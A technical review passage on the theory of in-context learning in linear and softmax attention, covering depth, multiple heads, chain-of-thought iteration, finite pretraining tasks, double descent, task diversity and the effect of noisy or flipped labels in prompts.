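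Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, study depth in a different limit, where their M goes to infinity while σ²/M stays fixed, so the inputs cause no sampling error but the noise remains. For Gaussian tasks, one layer is then optimal. This agrees with the bound above, since σ² grows without limit and the ratio of attention to ridge tends to 1. Their proof compares models that pass the same total number of measurements of β from the examples to the query. With a Gaussian prior, the remaining uncertainty depends on which directions the model measures, not on the results, so a deep model gains nothing by using earlier results to choose later measurements.

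They then construct tasks on which depth does help. Each coordinate of β is a node of a binary tree, and the nonzero coordinates lie along a single path from the root to a leaf. A deep model with feedforward blocks can measure one node per layer and use the result to select the next branch, whereas a single layer has to fix all its measurements in advance. The deep model therefore outperforms any single layer with the same number of measurements, but these tasks are no longer Gaussian and ridge regression is no longer optimal.

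### More heads

Extra heads don't expand the set of predictors that a single linear layer with full-size matrices can represent. Each head predicts x^⊤Γ_h u, so the heads sum to x^⊤(Σ_h Γ_h)u, which one head with the matrix Σ_h Γ_h can also compute.

Extra heads do help with softmax attention. Cui, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Superiority of Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Linear Regression*, derive the leading term of the error for long noise-free prompts and find that it is of order 1/M for both one head and two, with a smaller constant for two. A single softmax head can give the examples only positive weights, whereas the difference between two heads can be negative. Linear attention allows negative weights with a single head. Minimising Cui and colleagues' formulas for d = 5, with the signal variance set to 1, gives errors of about 19/M for one softmax head and 8/M for two. The linear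 layer's error is (d + 1)/M, or 6/M. So in this setting the second head mostly restores the ability to use negative weights, and it brings the model no closer to ridge regression than linear attention already is.

Heads play another role when there are several layers and the tasks are sparse. *How Transformers Utilize Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Learning?* trains transformers on tasks with 16 coefficients, at most four of which are nonzero. Switching off heads one at a time showed that all heads in the first layer matter about equally, while one head dominates in each later layer. After fine-tuning, a model with only the first layer's heads and the dominant head from each later layer performed almost as well as the full one. The paper proposes that the first layer reweights the inputs to emphasise the relevant coordinates, and later layers take gradient steps on the result. These transformers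 beat ridge regression when examples are few, which is possible because sparse tasks aren't Gaussian and ridge regression doesn't use their sparsity.

### Intermediate steps at test time

A model can also repeat one trained layer by writing down its current estimate and reading it again, a simple version of chain-of-thought, in which language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, study a linear attention layer that outputs an estimate of β instead of a label. At test time, each new estimate joins the prompt and the layer updates it:

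$$\hat\beta_{t+1}=\hat\beta_t+\Gamma\,(u-S\hat\beta_t),\qquad \hat\beta_0=0.$$

Pretraining optimizes only the first step. With unlimited noise-free pretraining tasks and H = I, this is not a disadvantage, because the best single step is also the best one to repeat. The error after t steps equals the error with t layers, so for M = 2d the remaining fractions are again 33%, 19%, 12% and so on. After many steps, each further step multiplies the error by 8/9 for M = 2d and by about 1/3 for M = 10d, so extra steps help far more when the prompt has more examples relative to d.

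Finite pretraining complicates this, since small errors in Γ enter at every step. Let τ be the number of pretraining tasks divided by d, with training and test prompts of equal length. Takanami and Pehlevan find a critical value τ_c that separates four kinds of behaviour. Above it, the error falls exponentially to zero if M > d. If M < d it levels off, because the prompt doesn't contain enough information. At the critical value the decay is only polynomial. Below it, a few steps help and further steps make the estimate worse, which the paper calls overthinking. For noise-free labels and α = M/d > 1 their formula simplifies to

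$$\tau_c=1+\frac{\alpha+3}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}.$$

For d = 20 and M = 40, the threshold is 3.5, or 70 pretraining tasks. It becomes infinite at M = d, which leads to the odd prediction that, with τ = 10, a model with M = d/2 is stable and levels off, while one with twice as many examples (M = d) is better at first but eventually diverges.

The derivation rests on one condition that the authors have not proved, but its results closely match their simulations. The test labels are always noise-free, so the theory leaves out the harm from fitting noise that appeared at σ² = 20 above. Fully trained linear and softmax attention models with d = 50 showed the same types of behaviour, although the softmax models improved more slowly.

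### Division by layer normalisation

Gradient steps only approach the inverse. For a single input variable the inverse is a division, and layer normalisation, a standard transformer component that divides a token's entries by their standard deviation, can carry it out directly. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, uses this idea, which goes back to Akyürek and colleagues, to build the least squares line

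$$\hat y=\bar y+\frac{C}{V}(x-\bar x)$$

with two layers of two linear attention heads. Here V is the variance of the context inputs and C their covariance with the labels. The first layer subtracts the means. In the second, one head computes C times the centred input and the other computes V, which is so much larger than the other entries that the normalisation in effect divides by it. The construction is approximate and needs many examples.

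Hagiwara then trained such a network ten times on prompts of 50 examples. The target was the least squares prediction, and a penalty pushed unneeded input and output weights to zero. If a network divides by V in this way, the reciprocal of its normalisation factor should correlate strongly with 1/V across prompts. The correlation exceeded 0.9 in two of the ten runs, but it was only 0.51 for the most accurate network, which probably reached the least squares answer in some other way.

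## Learning the weights from a finite number of tasks

A real layer can only approximate the ideal matrix Γ*, because it has to estimate the matrix's d² weights from a finite training set. Three numbers describe the size of that set: the number of prompts n, the number of different task vectors k, and the number of examples per prompt N. A claim that a model needs "more data" could refer to any of them. Suppose we build 4,000 prompts of 40 examples each from only ten task vectors. The set then contains 160,000 solved examples, and each task appears in about 400 prompts.

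They do different jobs. The length N determines how accurately u, the average of label times input, reflects the prompt's task. The task diversity k determines which task vectors the training covers. The number of prompts n determines how many equations there are for the weights, because each prompt supplies just one target, the query's label. (The N labels in the context are part of the model's input.)

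The papers use different letters for these numbers:

| | Prompts | Different tasks | Examples per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol here | n | k | N |
| Wu and colleagues | T | T | N |
| Lu and colleagues | n | k | ℓ |
| Takanami and colleagues | M | M₀ | L |
| Bai and Huang | P | P | N |

When every prompt has its own task, n and k are equal, so we can't tell from an experiment that varies them together which one was too small.

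### A bound for stochastic gradient descent

Wu and colleagues train Γ with one gradient step per prompt, on T prompts with T different tasks. The step sizes η_t decay geometrically from an initial value η₀, which must be at most a constant divided by tr(H) tr(H̃_N). For a start at Γ = 0, their bound on the expected extra risk, compared with the ideal Γ*, is

$$\mathbb E\,R_N(\Gamma_T)-R_N(\Gamma^*)\;\lesssim\;\operatorname{tr}\Big(H\tilde H_N\Big[\prod_{t=1}^T(I-\eta_tH\tilde H_N)\,\Gamma^*\Big]^2\Big)+(\psi^2\operatorname{tr}H+\sigma^2)\,\frac{D_{\rm eff}}{T_{\rm eff}},$$

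where the sign ≲ hides a constant factor. The first term is what gradient descent on the exact average risk would leave over. Each step multiplies the remaining error by a factor below 1, so this term decays exponentially. The second term is the variance from seeing only T tasks. It contains an effective number of tasks and an effective dimension:

$$T_{\rm eff}=\frac{T}{\log T},\qquad D_{\rm eff}=\sum_{i}\sum_j\min\big\{1,\,(T_{\rm eff}\,\eta_0\,\lambda_i\tilde\lambda_j)^2\big\}.$$

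Here λ_i and λ̃_j are the eigenvalues of H and H̃_N. The double sum has one term for each of the d² weights. In coordinates where H is diagonal, the product λ_iλ̃_j measures how strongly the loss responds to the weight in row i and column j. Weights that strongly affect the loss count fully toward D_eff. If the loss responds very weakly to a weight, that weight barely moves during training, so it picks up little noise and adds almost nothing to D_eff.

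In the worst case, when H = I and T is large, D_eff equals d², the number of weights in Γ. The bound, as a fraction of the variance of the labels, is then of order d²/T up to the logarithm. D_eff can be much smaller than d² when the spectrum of H decays quickly. In one of Wu and colleagues' experiments, the inputs have 100 dimensions with variances 2⁻¹, 2⁻², 2⁻³ and so on, N = 200, σ² = ψ² = 1, and η₀ = 0.1. After 100,000 tasks, the formula gives an effective dimension of about 21, compared with the 10,000 entries of Γ.

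The paper works out three spectra, with tr(H), ψ² and σ² all equal to 1 and the largest allowed step size:

| Eigenvalues of H | Bound on the extra risk |
|---|---|
| 1/s in s directions, with N ≤ s | N/s + T_eff/s² for T_eff ≤ s², then s²/T_eff |
| i^(−a), with a > 1 | T_eff^(1/a−1) · (1 + N^(−1/a) log T_eff + T_eff^(−1/(2a)) N^(2−1/(2a))) |
| 2^(−i) | (N² + log² T_eff)/T_eff |

The dimension d appears in none of the bounds, which is the basis for the paper's claim that pretraining needs only a small number of tasks. But the required number can still be large, because the last two rows assume that T_eff is much larger than N³, which is 64,000 for N = 40 and 8 million for N = 200. Prompt length matters because Γ* fits more of the weak directions when prompts are longer, and those directions take longer to learn. In the first row, the bound for few tasks is small because even the ideal layer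 is barely better than predicting zero when N is far below s, so an untrained layer is already close to ideal.

In the experiments, the layer's error fell nearly to that of ridge regression as the number of tasks rose from 10 to 100,000. Changing d from 10 to 100 made little difference when the spectrum decayed quickly, as the theory predicts. A three-layer transformer with d = 20 and N = 40 also approached ridge regression as the number of tasks grew. It was trained on 64 prompts from each task, so n was 64 times k in that experiment.

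### Pretraining as a regression with d² unknowns

The exact theory of Lu and colleagues shows how the error behaves when prompts are scarce, which an upper bound can't do. Like Bai and Huang, they treat pretraining as a linear regression with one data point per prompt. The inputs are the products x_i u_j, and the unknown coefficients are the d² entries of Γ. They solve this regression on a fixed training set with a ridge penalty, then let the penalty go to zero.

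They take d to infinity while three ratios stay fixed:

$$\alpha=\frac Nd,\qquad \kappa=\frac kd,\qquad \tau=\frac n{d^2}.$$

Each ratio compares an amount of data with what it must determine or cover: the d coefficients of β for a single prompt, d directions for the list of tasks, and d² weights for all the prompts together. The inputs are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. From here on, ψ² = 1, all errors are fractions of the variance of the true answers, and ρ = σ²/d is the noise on the same scale. The derivation uses heuristic steps from random matrix theory, which the paper checks against simulations.

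When every prompt has a new task, so that κ is infinite, the paper's result reduces to a familiar formula. Let q = (d + σ²)/N, the strength of the fluctuations in u. The ideal shrinkage factor is then γ = 1/(1 + q) for large d, and the ideal layer has total risk s = 1 − γ + ρ. The trained layer has risk

$$\frac{s}{1-\tau}+(1-\tau)\gamma\quad(\tau<1),\qquad\qquad \frac{\tau}{\tau-1}\,s\quad(\tau>1).$$

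This is the classical error of least squares with d² coefficients. The ideal layer's own error s plays the part of the label noise.

The table gives the excess risk (after subtracting ρ) for d = 20, N = 40 and σ² = 1. The last column uses the standard formula for ridge regression with the same signal and noise, and the best ridge penalty for each n. All numbers are large-d approximations.

| Prompts n | τ | No penalty | Best penalty |
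|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 1.07 | 0.82 |
| 360 | 0.9 | 3.96 | 0.71 |
| 400 | 1 | infinite | 0.69 |
| 800 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| 4,000 | 10 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| unlimited | infinite | 0.34 | 0.34 |

When trained without a penalty, the layer does slightly better than always predicting zero with fewer than about 160 prompts, worse with between 160 and 640, and better again with more than 640. It needs 11d² = 4,400 prompts to bring the total risk within 10% of the ideal. Wu and colleagues' bound has the same d²/n rate, but would require about 120,000 prompts if its hidden constant were 1. Some of that difference comes from the bound's logarithm, and some from its use of the full label variance where the exact formula has only s.

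### The double-descent peak

As the number of training prompts n grows, the error falls slightly, rises to infinity at n = d², and then falls again, a pattern statisticians call double descent. With fewer than d² prompts, many weight matrices reproduce every query label in the training set exactly, and the fitted matrix is the smallest of them. At n = d² only one such matrix exists. It must fit even the errors that the ideal layer would make on those prompts, which requires very large entries. Beyond d² an exact fit is no longer possible, and the errors begin to average out.

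The peak remains even when the labels have no noise. With σ² = 0, s is still 1 − γ, because even the ideal layer gives the wrong answer on most prompts. In this regression, input-sampling error again acts as label noise.

Bai and Huang trace the peak to the curvature of the training loss. They drop the weights that multiply squared labels and show that the eigenvalues of the second-derivative matrix follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, scaled by 1 + (d + 1)/N, the same factor as in the second moment of the sample covariance. The smallest nonzero eigenvalue approaches zero as n approaches d². In their simulations with d = 10, it was about 10⁻⁷ at 100 prompts. The solution divides by these eigenvalues, so a small error in the data becomes a large error in the weights along directions with small eigenvalues.

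Their solution also shows how the error changes during training. With d = 10, N = 100 and a small penalty, training on 10 prompts drove the training loss almost to zero while the test loss rose. With 100 prompts, the test loss fell throughout. Bai and Huang describe this as a change from memorisation to generalisation as task diversity grows. But each prompt has its own task, and 10 tasks already span all 10 dimensions. The clearest problem with the small training set is that it has too few prompts, since 10 prompts can't determine 110 weights.

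Lu and colleagues' simulations, with d = 100 and ρ = 0.01, closely match the predicted peak. They also trained transformers made of softmax attention and small feedforward networks, with N = d and d = 20, 40 and 80, on fixed training sets for about 10,000 passes. All of these models showed double descent. The theory predicts that the number of prompts at which the training error stops being zero grows as d². The fitted exponents were 1.87 for linear attention with separate matrices, 1.66 for softmax attention alone, and 2.13 and 2.08 for two and three full blocks. The exponent of 1.66 is the furthest from the predicted 2, since it means that quadrupling d multiplies the threshold by about ten instead of sixteen.

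The peak depends on training to an exact fit. A ridge penalty removes it, and stopping training early has a similar effect. Lu and colleagues consider double descent unlikely in language models, noting that these models are trained on most of their data about once.

### A limited list of tasks

Now suppose that prompts are plentiful but come from only k task vectors. For a layer with a = c = 0 the average training loss is quadratic in β, so it depends on the list only through one matrix,

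$$R=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^k\beta_j\beta_j^\top.$$

In a direction where R has eigenvalue r, the best weight is g = r/(r + q). With infinitely many tasks, R is the identity and g = γ = 1/(1 + q). When k < d, at least d − k directions have r = 0, so the layer gives them zero weight.

Let angle brackets denote an average over the eigenvalues of R. For n > d² and no penalty, Lu and colleagues' two error formulas can then take this form:

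$$\boxed{\;e_{\rm listed}=\frac{\tau}{\tau-1}\big(\rho+q\langle g\rangle\big),\qquad e_{\rm new}=\rho+\langle(1-g)^2\rangle+q\langle g^2\rangle+(1+q)\,m\,\frac{\rho+q\langle g\rangle}{\tau-1}\;}$$

The first is the error on new prompts from the listed tasks, and the second is the error on new tasks. In the second formula, the terms after ρ come from shrinkage, from fluctuations within the prompt (input sampling and label noise together), and from the limited number of prompts. The number m is the average of 1/(r + q), and the Marchenko–Pastur law gives

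$$m=\frac{2}{q+1-\frac1\kappa+\sqrt{\big(q+1-\frac1\kappa\big)^2+\frac{4q}{\kappa}}},\qquad \langle g\rangle=1-qm,\qquad \langle g^2\rangle=1-2qm-q^2\frac{dm}{dq}.$$

For n < d² the new-task error has a similar but longer formula, in which μ is q times m with κ/τ in place of κ:

$$e_{\rm new}=\frac{\tau(1+q)}{1-\tau}\Big[1-\tau(1-\mu)^2+\mu\Big(\frac\rho q-1\Big)\Big]-2\tau(1-\mu)+1+\rho.$$

The following excess risks are for d = 20, N = 40, σ² = 1 and n = 4,000.

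| Different tasks k | New tasks | Listed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| 40 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| 400 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| unlimited | 0.39 | 0.39 |

With five training tasks, the layer does very well on those five and little better than predicting zero on any others. Training on more tasks makes it better on new tasks and worse on the training tasks, because it can no longer reduce its error by ignoring most directions. When the number of training tasks k is large, the difference between the two columns falls as 1/k, and here it is about 3.5/k.

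### When longer prompts hurt

Longer prompts always lower the error if every prompt has a new task, but they can raise it if the tasks come from a limited list. The next table varies the length of the training and test prompts together, with k = 10 and n = 4,000 fixed.

| Examples N | New tasks | Listed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 400 | 0.61 | 0.03 |
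| 2,000 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

The error on new tasks is lowest with prompts of roughly 300 examples. The ten training tasks span half of the 20 dimensions. In the other half, the vector u contains only fluctuations during training, and their variance q shrinks as prompts get longer. The weights in these directions are fitted to noise in the query labels, and smaller fluctuations require larger weights. A new task has a full-sized signal in the same directions, which the large weights multiply. As prompts get longer, the error eventually grows in proportion to their length N.

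Lu and colleagues find that the new-task error goes to infinity with N whenever κ is at most 1 and at most τ. They say this condition does not depend on the noise, but at σ² = 0 their formula levels off at a finite value, as the explanation above suggests. When τ < 1, the error on listed tasks also diverges, but only at κ = τ.

This divergence, like the double-descent peak, comes from fitting without a meaningful penalty. If N goes to infinity before the penalty goes to zero, the error stays finite. Simulations with a tiny fixed penalty followed the diverging curve, so the effect does occur with that procedure. A penalty that grew suitably with N would remove it. When κ and τ are both above 1, very long prompts leave an excess risk of only ρκ/((κ − 1)(τ − 1)). The paper finds numerically that even this is sometimes higher than the error at a moderate prompt length.

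### From memorising tasks to learning new ones

The theory of task diversity was meant to account for an experiment. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on limited lists of regression tasks. As Lu and colleagues summarise the result, there was a threshold in the number of tasks. Below it, the transformer behaved like the best possible predictor for someone who knows that the task is on the list:

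$$\hat\beta=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^k\beta_j\,e^{-|\mathbf y-X\beta_j|^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{j=1}^k e^{-|\mathbf y-X\beta_j|^2/2\sigma^2}}.$$

This predictor compares the prompt with every listed task and averages the tasks that fit. Above the threshold, the transformer's predictions came close to those of ridge regression, which does not use the list. This is surprising because the training data still came from the list, so a model that matched its training distribution perfectly would have kept using the list.

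Lu and colleagues again compare the errors on new and listed tasks. The difference is zero for ridge regression. For the list-based predictor, it falls slowly because a new task is close to a listed one only when the list densely fills a d-dimensional space. On long prompts, the difference shrinks as k^(−2/(d−1)), so halving it requires about 700 times as many tasks when d = 20. For linear attention, the difference falls much faster, as 1/k.

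For linear attention the transition becomes sharp when prompts are both very long and very numerous. If α and τ go to infinity with a fixed ratio, the difference tends to

$$(1-\kappa)\Big(1+\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\,\frac{\alpha}{\tau}\Big)\quad(\kappa<1),\qquad\qquad 0\quad(\kappa>1).$$

The paper prints the ratio as τ/α, but its own error formulas give α/τ, and only α/τ agrees with the divergence for long prompts. The threshold is at k = d because fewer than d task vectors leave some directions uncovered, and the layer misses a new task's component in those directions. With d or more, the task vectors span the whole space, and the layer can recover any task from a long enough prompt. At N = 40, the table for different k shows no visible jump at the threshold.

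This explains part of the original finding. It gives a reason for a transition and a scale for it, a number of tasks proportional to d instead of exponential in d. But a linear attention layer can't compute either of the predictors that the transformers switched between. It can't store individual tasks, and two lists with the same matrix R lead to the same ideal weights. Memorisation here means neglecting the directions that the list doesn't cover, which is much cruder than recognising a task.

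The transformer experiments offer some support for k/d as the relevant scale. Lu and colleagues trained ten two-block softmax models for each setting, with N = d, n = 10d² and ρ = 0.01. When they plotted the difference between the two errors against k/d, the curves for d = 20, 40 and 80 agreed well. The difference approached zero at a value of k/d below 1, so these models needed fewer tasks than the linear theory suggests.

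### Training tasks that differ from test tasks

New tasks have so far come from the same distribution as the listed ones. Letey, Lu and Pehlevan, in *Pretrain–Test Task Alignment Model for In-Context Learning by Linear Attention*, let the two distributions have different covariance matrices, C_train and C_test. The new-task error then splits into two parts. One depends on C_test only through its trace, meaning the total strength of the test tasks. The other measures how well the training tasks cover the test tasks. For n > d², no penalty and tr(C_train) = d, it reads

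$$e_{\rm align}=\frac1d\operatorname{tr}\Big[C_{\rm test}\Big(q^2(R+qI)^{-2}+\frac{e_{\rm listed}}{\tau}(R+qI)^{-1}\Big)\Big].$$

The matrix q²(R + qI)⁻² has eigenvalues (1 − g)², so the first piece adds up the test variance that the layer's shrinkage removes. It is large when test tasks lie in directions that are rare among the listed tasks. The second piece is the error from having finitely many prompts. The theory replaces the random matrices with deterministic ones that depend on C_train, κ and q.

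Letey and colleagues tested this measure on a two-layer transformer with softmax attention, keeping the training tasks fixed and varying the test tasks. The rank correlation between the measure and the transformer's error averaged 0.99, compared with 0.96 for the simpler measure tr(C_test C_train⁻¹) and 0.40 for a standard kernel-based similarity score. The margin over the simpler measure is small, so most of the benefit may come from weighting test variance by the inverse of training variance. But the exact measure also accounts for the number of tasks and the prompt length.

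Training on more tasks can even increase the error. This can happen when all training tasks lie in one half of the dimensions and the test task lies in the other half. With d = 20, N = 40, σ² = 1 and unlimited prompts, a layer trained on very few tasks has outputs close to zero, and its excess risk is close to 1. A layer trained on many tasks still doesn't use the test task's directions, but its output now includes fluctuations from the other half, which raise its excess risk to 1.16. In Letey and colleagues' simulations with d = 120, the error fell steadily as k grew for well-aligned test tasks but could rise for badly aligned ones.

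Training on exactly the test distribution isn't always best. In one of the paper's examples, the variances of both the training and the test tasks fall off as a power law across dimensions. When there were few training tasks, making the power law steeper in training than at test lowered the test error. A plausible reason is that a few tasks can cover only a few directions, so they help more when they cover the directions in which the test tasks vary most.

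### Low-rank tasks

In many applications the tasks have something in common, which Takanami and colleagues model with task vectors that all lie in one subspace of dimension r, scaled to keep the total signal the same. A layer that learns the subspace can discard every fluctuation outside it. With unlimited prompts and tasks, its excess risk on tasks from the subspace is q/(d/r + q). For d = 20, N = 40, σ² = 1 and r = 5, the excess risk is 0.12, compared with 0.34 for unrestricted tasks.

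The low rank also reduces the number of tasks needed because, as before, r independent task vectors are enough to span the subspace. Five tasks could therefore be enough where unrestricted tasks would require twenty. However, there are still d² weights, and the paper's condition for plentiful data is still n > d².

Takanami and colleagues report a sharp phase transition in the error as the rank changes, between a regime where the model can fully use the low-rank structure and one where it can't. The span argument would put this transition at r = k for long prompts, which is also the paper's boundary between its "task-rich" and "task-deficient" regimes. They also find that the finite training data act as an implicit regulariser and stabilise the learning of low-rank tasks. The matrix R + qI may explain this. R is zero outside the subspace, but the fluctuations in finite prompts add q in every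 direction and keep the matrix invertible.

Their split of the prediction into an algorithmic part and two noise terms shows how each part changes with prompt length. In an example with d = 60, r = 54, k = 90 and n = 8,100, the error of the algorithmic part fell steadily as prompts got longer. The noise term tied to the pretraining tasks was smaller for listed tasks than for new ones from the same subspace, and for the new ones it grew with prompt length. The other noise term depends on the part of the prompt's estimate that lies outside the subspace. For a task with a component there, this term grows as √N, the same amplification that makes long prompts harmful when k is below d.

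A layer that fully uses the subspace therefore does worse on tasks that extend beyond it. If r = 5 and d = 20, a task with no preferred direction has on average three quarters of its signal outside the subspace, and the layer loses all of that signal, however long the prompt.

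## Noisy and wrong labels in the prompt

So far, the labels in test prompts have been as noisy as those in training. They could also be noisier or cleaner, or wrong in a consistent direction, as when someone swaps "positive" and "negative" in a fifth of the examples. Adding examples removes the effect of random noise at any level, but not the effect of swapped labels. The inputs still follow the training distribution. Unless stated otherwise, H = I and ψ² = 1, and errors are again excess risks on the original scale, where always predicting zero gives an error of d.

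### Random noise at the training level

Label noise of variance σ² adds γ²dσ²/M to the error, where M is the number of examples in the test prompt, so doubling M halves this term. With d = 20, N = 40 and σ² = 20, the term is 2.44 for M = 40 and 0.24 for M = 400.

This term understates how much the noise increases the error, because training on noisier prompts also lowers γ*. For N = M = 40, the term peaks at 3.28 when σ² = N + d + 1 = 61. It falls at higher σ² because the layer shrinks its predictions so strongly that little of the noise reaches them. The total error is 13.44 at σ² = 61, of which shrinkage accounts for 9.04, and it keeps rising towards 20 as σ² increases.

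### Random noise at another level

Suppose the training labels have noise of variance σ² and the test labels have noise of variance a, with M = N. The weight from training and the weight that would suit the test prompt are

$$\gamma_{\rm train}=\frac N{N+d+1+\sigma^2},\qquad \gamma_{\rm test}=\frac N{N+d+1+a}.$$

The error on the test prompt is a parabola in γ. Its minimum is at γ_test and its leading coefficient is d(1 + (d + 1 + a)/N), which equals d/γ_test. Training on the wrong noise level therefore costs

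$$\boxed{\;\frac{d\,(\gamma_{\rm train}-\gamma_{\rm test})^2}{\gamma_{\rm test}}=\frac{dN(a-\sigma^2)^2}{(N+d+1+\sigma^2)^2\,(N+d+1+a)}\;}$$

The next table gives the total error for d = 20 and N = M = 40.

| Training noise σ² | Test noise 0 | Test noise 20 | Test noise 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.89 | 11.19 | 28.38 |
| 20 | 7.68 | 10.12 | 19.88 |
| 100 | 11.94 | 12.56 | 15.03 |

A small mismatch between training and test noise adds little error. For a layer trained on clean labels and tested at a = 1, the increase is only 0.003, because the noise is small compared with N + d + 1. When the mismatch is larger, training with too little noise adds more error than training with too much. Training on clean labels and testing at a = 20 adds 1.06, while training at a = 20 and testing on clean labels adds 0.80.

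The error is a parabola in γ with its minimum at γ_test. At γ = 0 the layer always predicts zero and its error is d, so by symmetry it does worse than predicting zero exactly when its γ is more than twice γ_test. For the layer trained on clean labels, this happens when the test noise exceeds 61, about three times the signal variance.

On long prompts, the test noise averages out whatever its level, but the shrinkage from training remains. With unlimited examples in the prompt, the three layers in the table have errors of 2.37, 5.12 and 11.30, so the layer trained on clean labels is best even if the test labels are very noisy.

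For a general H, the quadratic form of Wu and colleagues turns the cost for M = N into a sum over the eigenvectors of H:

$$\psi^2\sum_j\frac{\lambda_j^2\,(\gamma_{j,\rm train}-\gamma_{j,\rm test})^2}{\gamma_{j,\rm test}}.$$

The noise affects γ_j through the term σ²/ψ², which adds to (N + 1)λ_j + tr(H). Changing the noise therefore changes the weight by a larger factor in directions where the inputs vary little.

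Softmax transformers also seem to benefit from noise in training. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) found in *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels* that training with noise made these models more accurate on noisy prompts, even at noise variances below 1, where the formula for linear attention predicts almost no effect.

### When one more example hurts

Should we add an example to a prompt if its label is unreliable? Let the prompt have M examples with noise variance a, and let the new example have noise variance b. The layer weights all examples equally. Shrinkage doesn't depend on the number of examples, so only the remaining terms change, from

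$$\gamma^2d\,\frac{d+1+a}{M}\qquad\text{to}\qquad \gamma^2d\left[\frac{d+1}{M+1}+\frac{Ma+b}{(M+1)^2}\right].$$

The factor γ²d cancels from the comparison. Multiplying through by (M + 1)² shows that the new example raises the error only if

$$\boxed{\;b>\Big(1+\frac1M\Big)(d+1)+\Big(2+\frac1M\Big)a\;}$$

For d = 20 and 40 clean examples, the threshold is 21.5. The signal variance is 20, so a label with more noise than signal can still help. If the existing labels have noise variance 20, the threshold rises to 62.

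The rule is easier to understand if we add the interference from the other coefficients to the label noise. Each existing example then has effective noise d + 1 + a, and the new one has d + 1 + b. The boxed condition is the same as

$$d+1+b>\Big(2+\frac1M\Big)(d+1+a),$$

so the new example hurts only if its effective noise is more than about twice that of the others. In particular, an example as noisy as the rest never hurts.

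The threshold is high partly because linear attention's estimate is already so inaccurate before the noisy label is added. Least squares would predict perfectly from 40 clean examples in 20 dimensions, so any noise in an additional label would make its prediction worse.

Adding a batch of bad examples can lower the error even when adding a single one raises it. If we add k examples instead of one, the factor 2 + 1/M becomes 2 + k/M. For example, with 40 clean examples and new ones with b = 30, adding 1 to 17 of the new examples raises the error, but adding 18 or more lowers it, because the benefit of a larger sample then exceeds the harm from the worse labels.

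The harm comes from weighting all examples equally. If each example were weighted in inverse proportion to its effective noise, every additional example would be useful. An example with b = 100 would then get 21/121, or 17%, of the weight of a clean one. *Gating is Weighting* (2025) analyses gated linear attention, a variant that can weight examples unequally. The loss for this variant has the sum of the squared weights in place of 1/M. But a gate can reduce the weight of a noisy label only if something in the prompt distinguishes that label from the others.

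### Labels wrong in a consistent direction

Now let each context label have its sign flipped with probability p, while the true answer to the query stays the same. A flipped example contributes −β to the expected average of label times input, and a correct one contributes β. The average therefore tends to (1 − 2p)β, and the error on a long prompt tends to

$$d\,\big(1-\gamma(1-2p)\big)^2.$$

With p = 0.2 and γ close to 1, this is 16% of the signal variance, however many examples the prompt contains. For a finite prompt there is an additional fluctuation term,

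$$\frac{\gamma^2d\,\big(d+2-(1-2p)^2\big)}{M},$$

which is almost the same as without flips. The harm from flipped labels is thus mostly bias under both conventions discussed earlier.

Flipping a fraction p = 0.2 of the labels produces a mean squared change of 4pd = 16 when d = 20. The table compares this with random noise of the same size, for a layer trained on 40 clean examples (γ = 0.656).

| Test examples M | Correct labels | Random noise, variance 16 | 20% flipped |
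|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6.89 | 10.33 | 12.01 |
| 400 | 2.82 | 3.17 | 7.82 |
| infinite | 2.37 | 2.37 | 7.36 |

With 40 examples, random noise and flipped labels increase the prediction error by similar amounts. With 400, random noise adds almost no error, but flipped labels still nearly triple it.

A consistent label error can be harmless when the prompt is long. If every label is too high by the same constant c, the error in the average is c times the mean of the inputs, which tends to zero as the prompt grows. The offset acts exactly like random noise of variance c². An error remains after averaging only if it is correlated with the inputs. For example, if a share p of the labels comes from another task β′, the average tends to (1 − p)β + pβ′. If β′ is independent of β and has the same distribution, p = 0.2 leaves an error of 8% of the signal for γ near 1, half as much as flipping the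 same share of labels.

Training on flipped context labels with correct query labels would partly solve the problem. The best weight is then

$$\gamma=\frac{(1-2p)N}{(1-2p)^2N+d+2-(1-2p)^2},$$

which tends to 1/(1 − 2p) as the prompts get longer. For p = 0.2 and d = 20, it is 0.67 at N = 40 and 1.45 at N = 400, so with enough examples the layer amplifies its estimate to undo the flips. This only works if the share of flipped labels at test is close to the share in training.

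Classification is much less sensitive to flips, because only the sign of the prediction matters and multiplying by 1 − 2p preserves it whenever p < ½. Frei and Vardi (2024), in *Trained Transformer Classifiers Generalize and Exhibit Benign Overfitting In-Context*, prove this for a layer of the same form, x^⊤Γu, trained with a classification loss. Their inputs form two clusters, centred at μ for label +1 and at −μ for label −1, with a new μ for every task. The average of label times input is then approximately

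$$(1-2p)\,\mu+\frac{z}{\sqrt M},$$

where z is standard Gaussian when the clusters have identity covariance. For p < ½, the probability of a wrong answer is at most p plus terms that vanish when the dimension, the cluster separation and the prompt are large enough. The p is there only because the query's own label may be flipped. No training label was flipped, so the layer did not have to learn this tolerance from noisy data.

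Tolerating flips still takes more examples. At p = 0.4, the signal in the average is a fifth of its usual size, and reducing the noise by the same factor takes 25 times as many examples. In the same situation, a regression layer with γ = 1 would lose 64% of the signal variance, and a longer prompt would not recover it.

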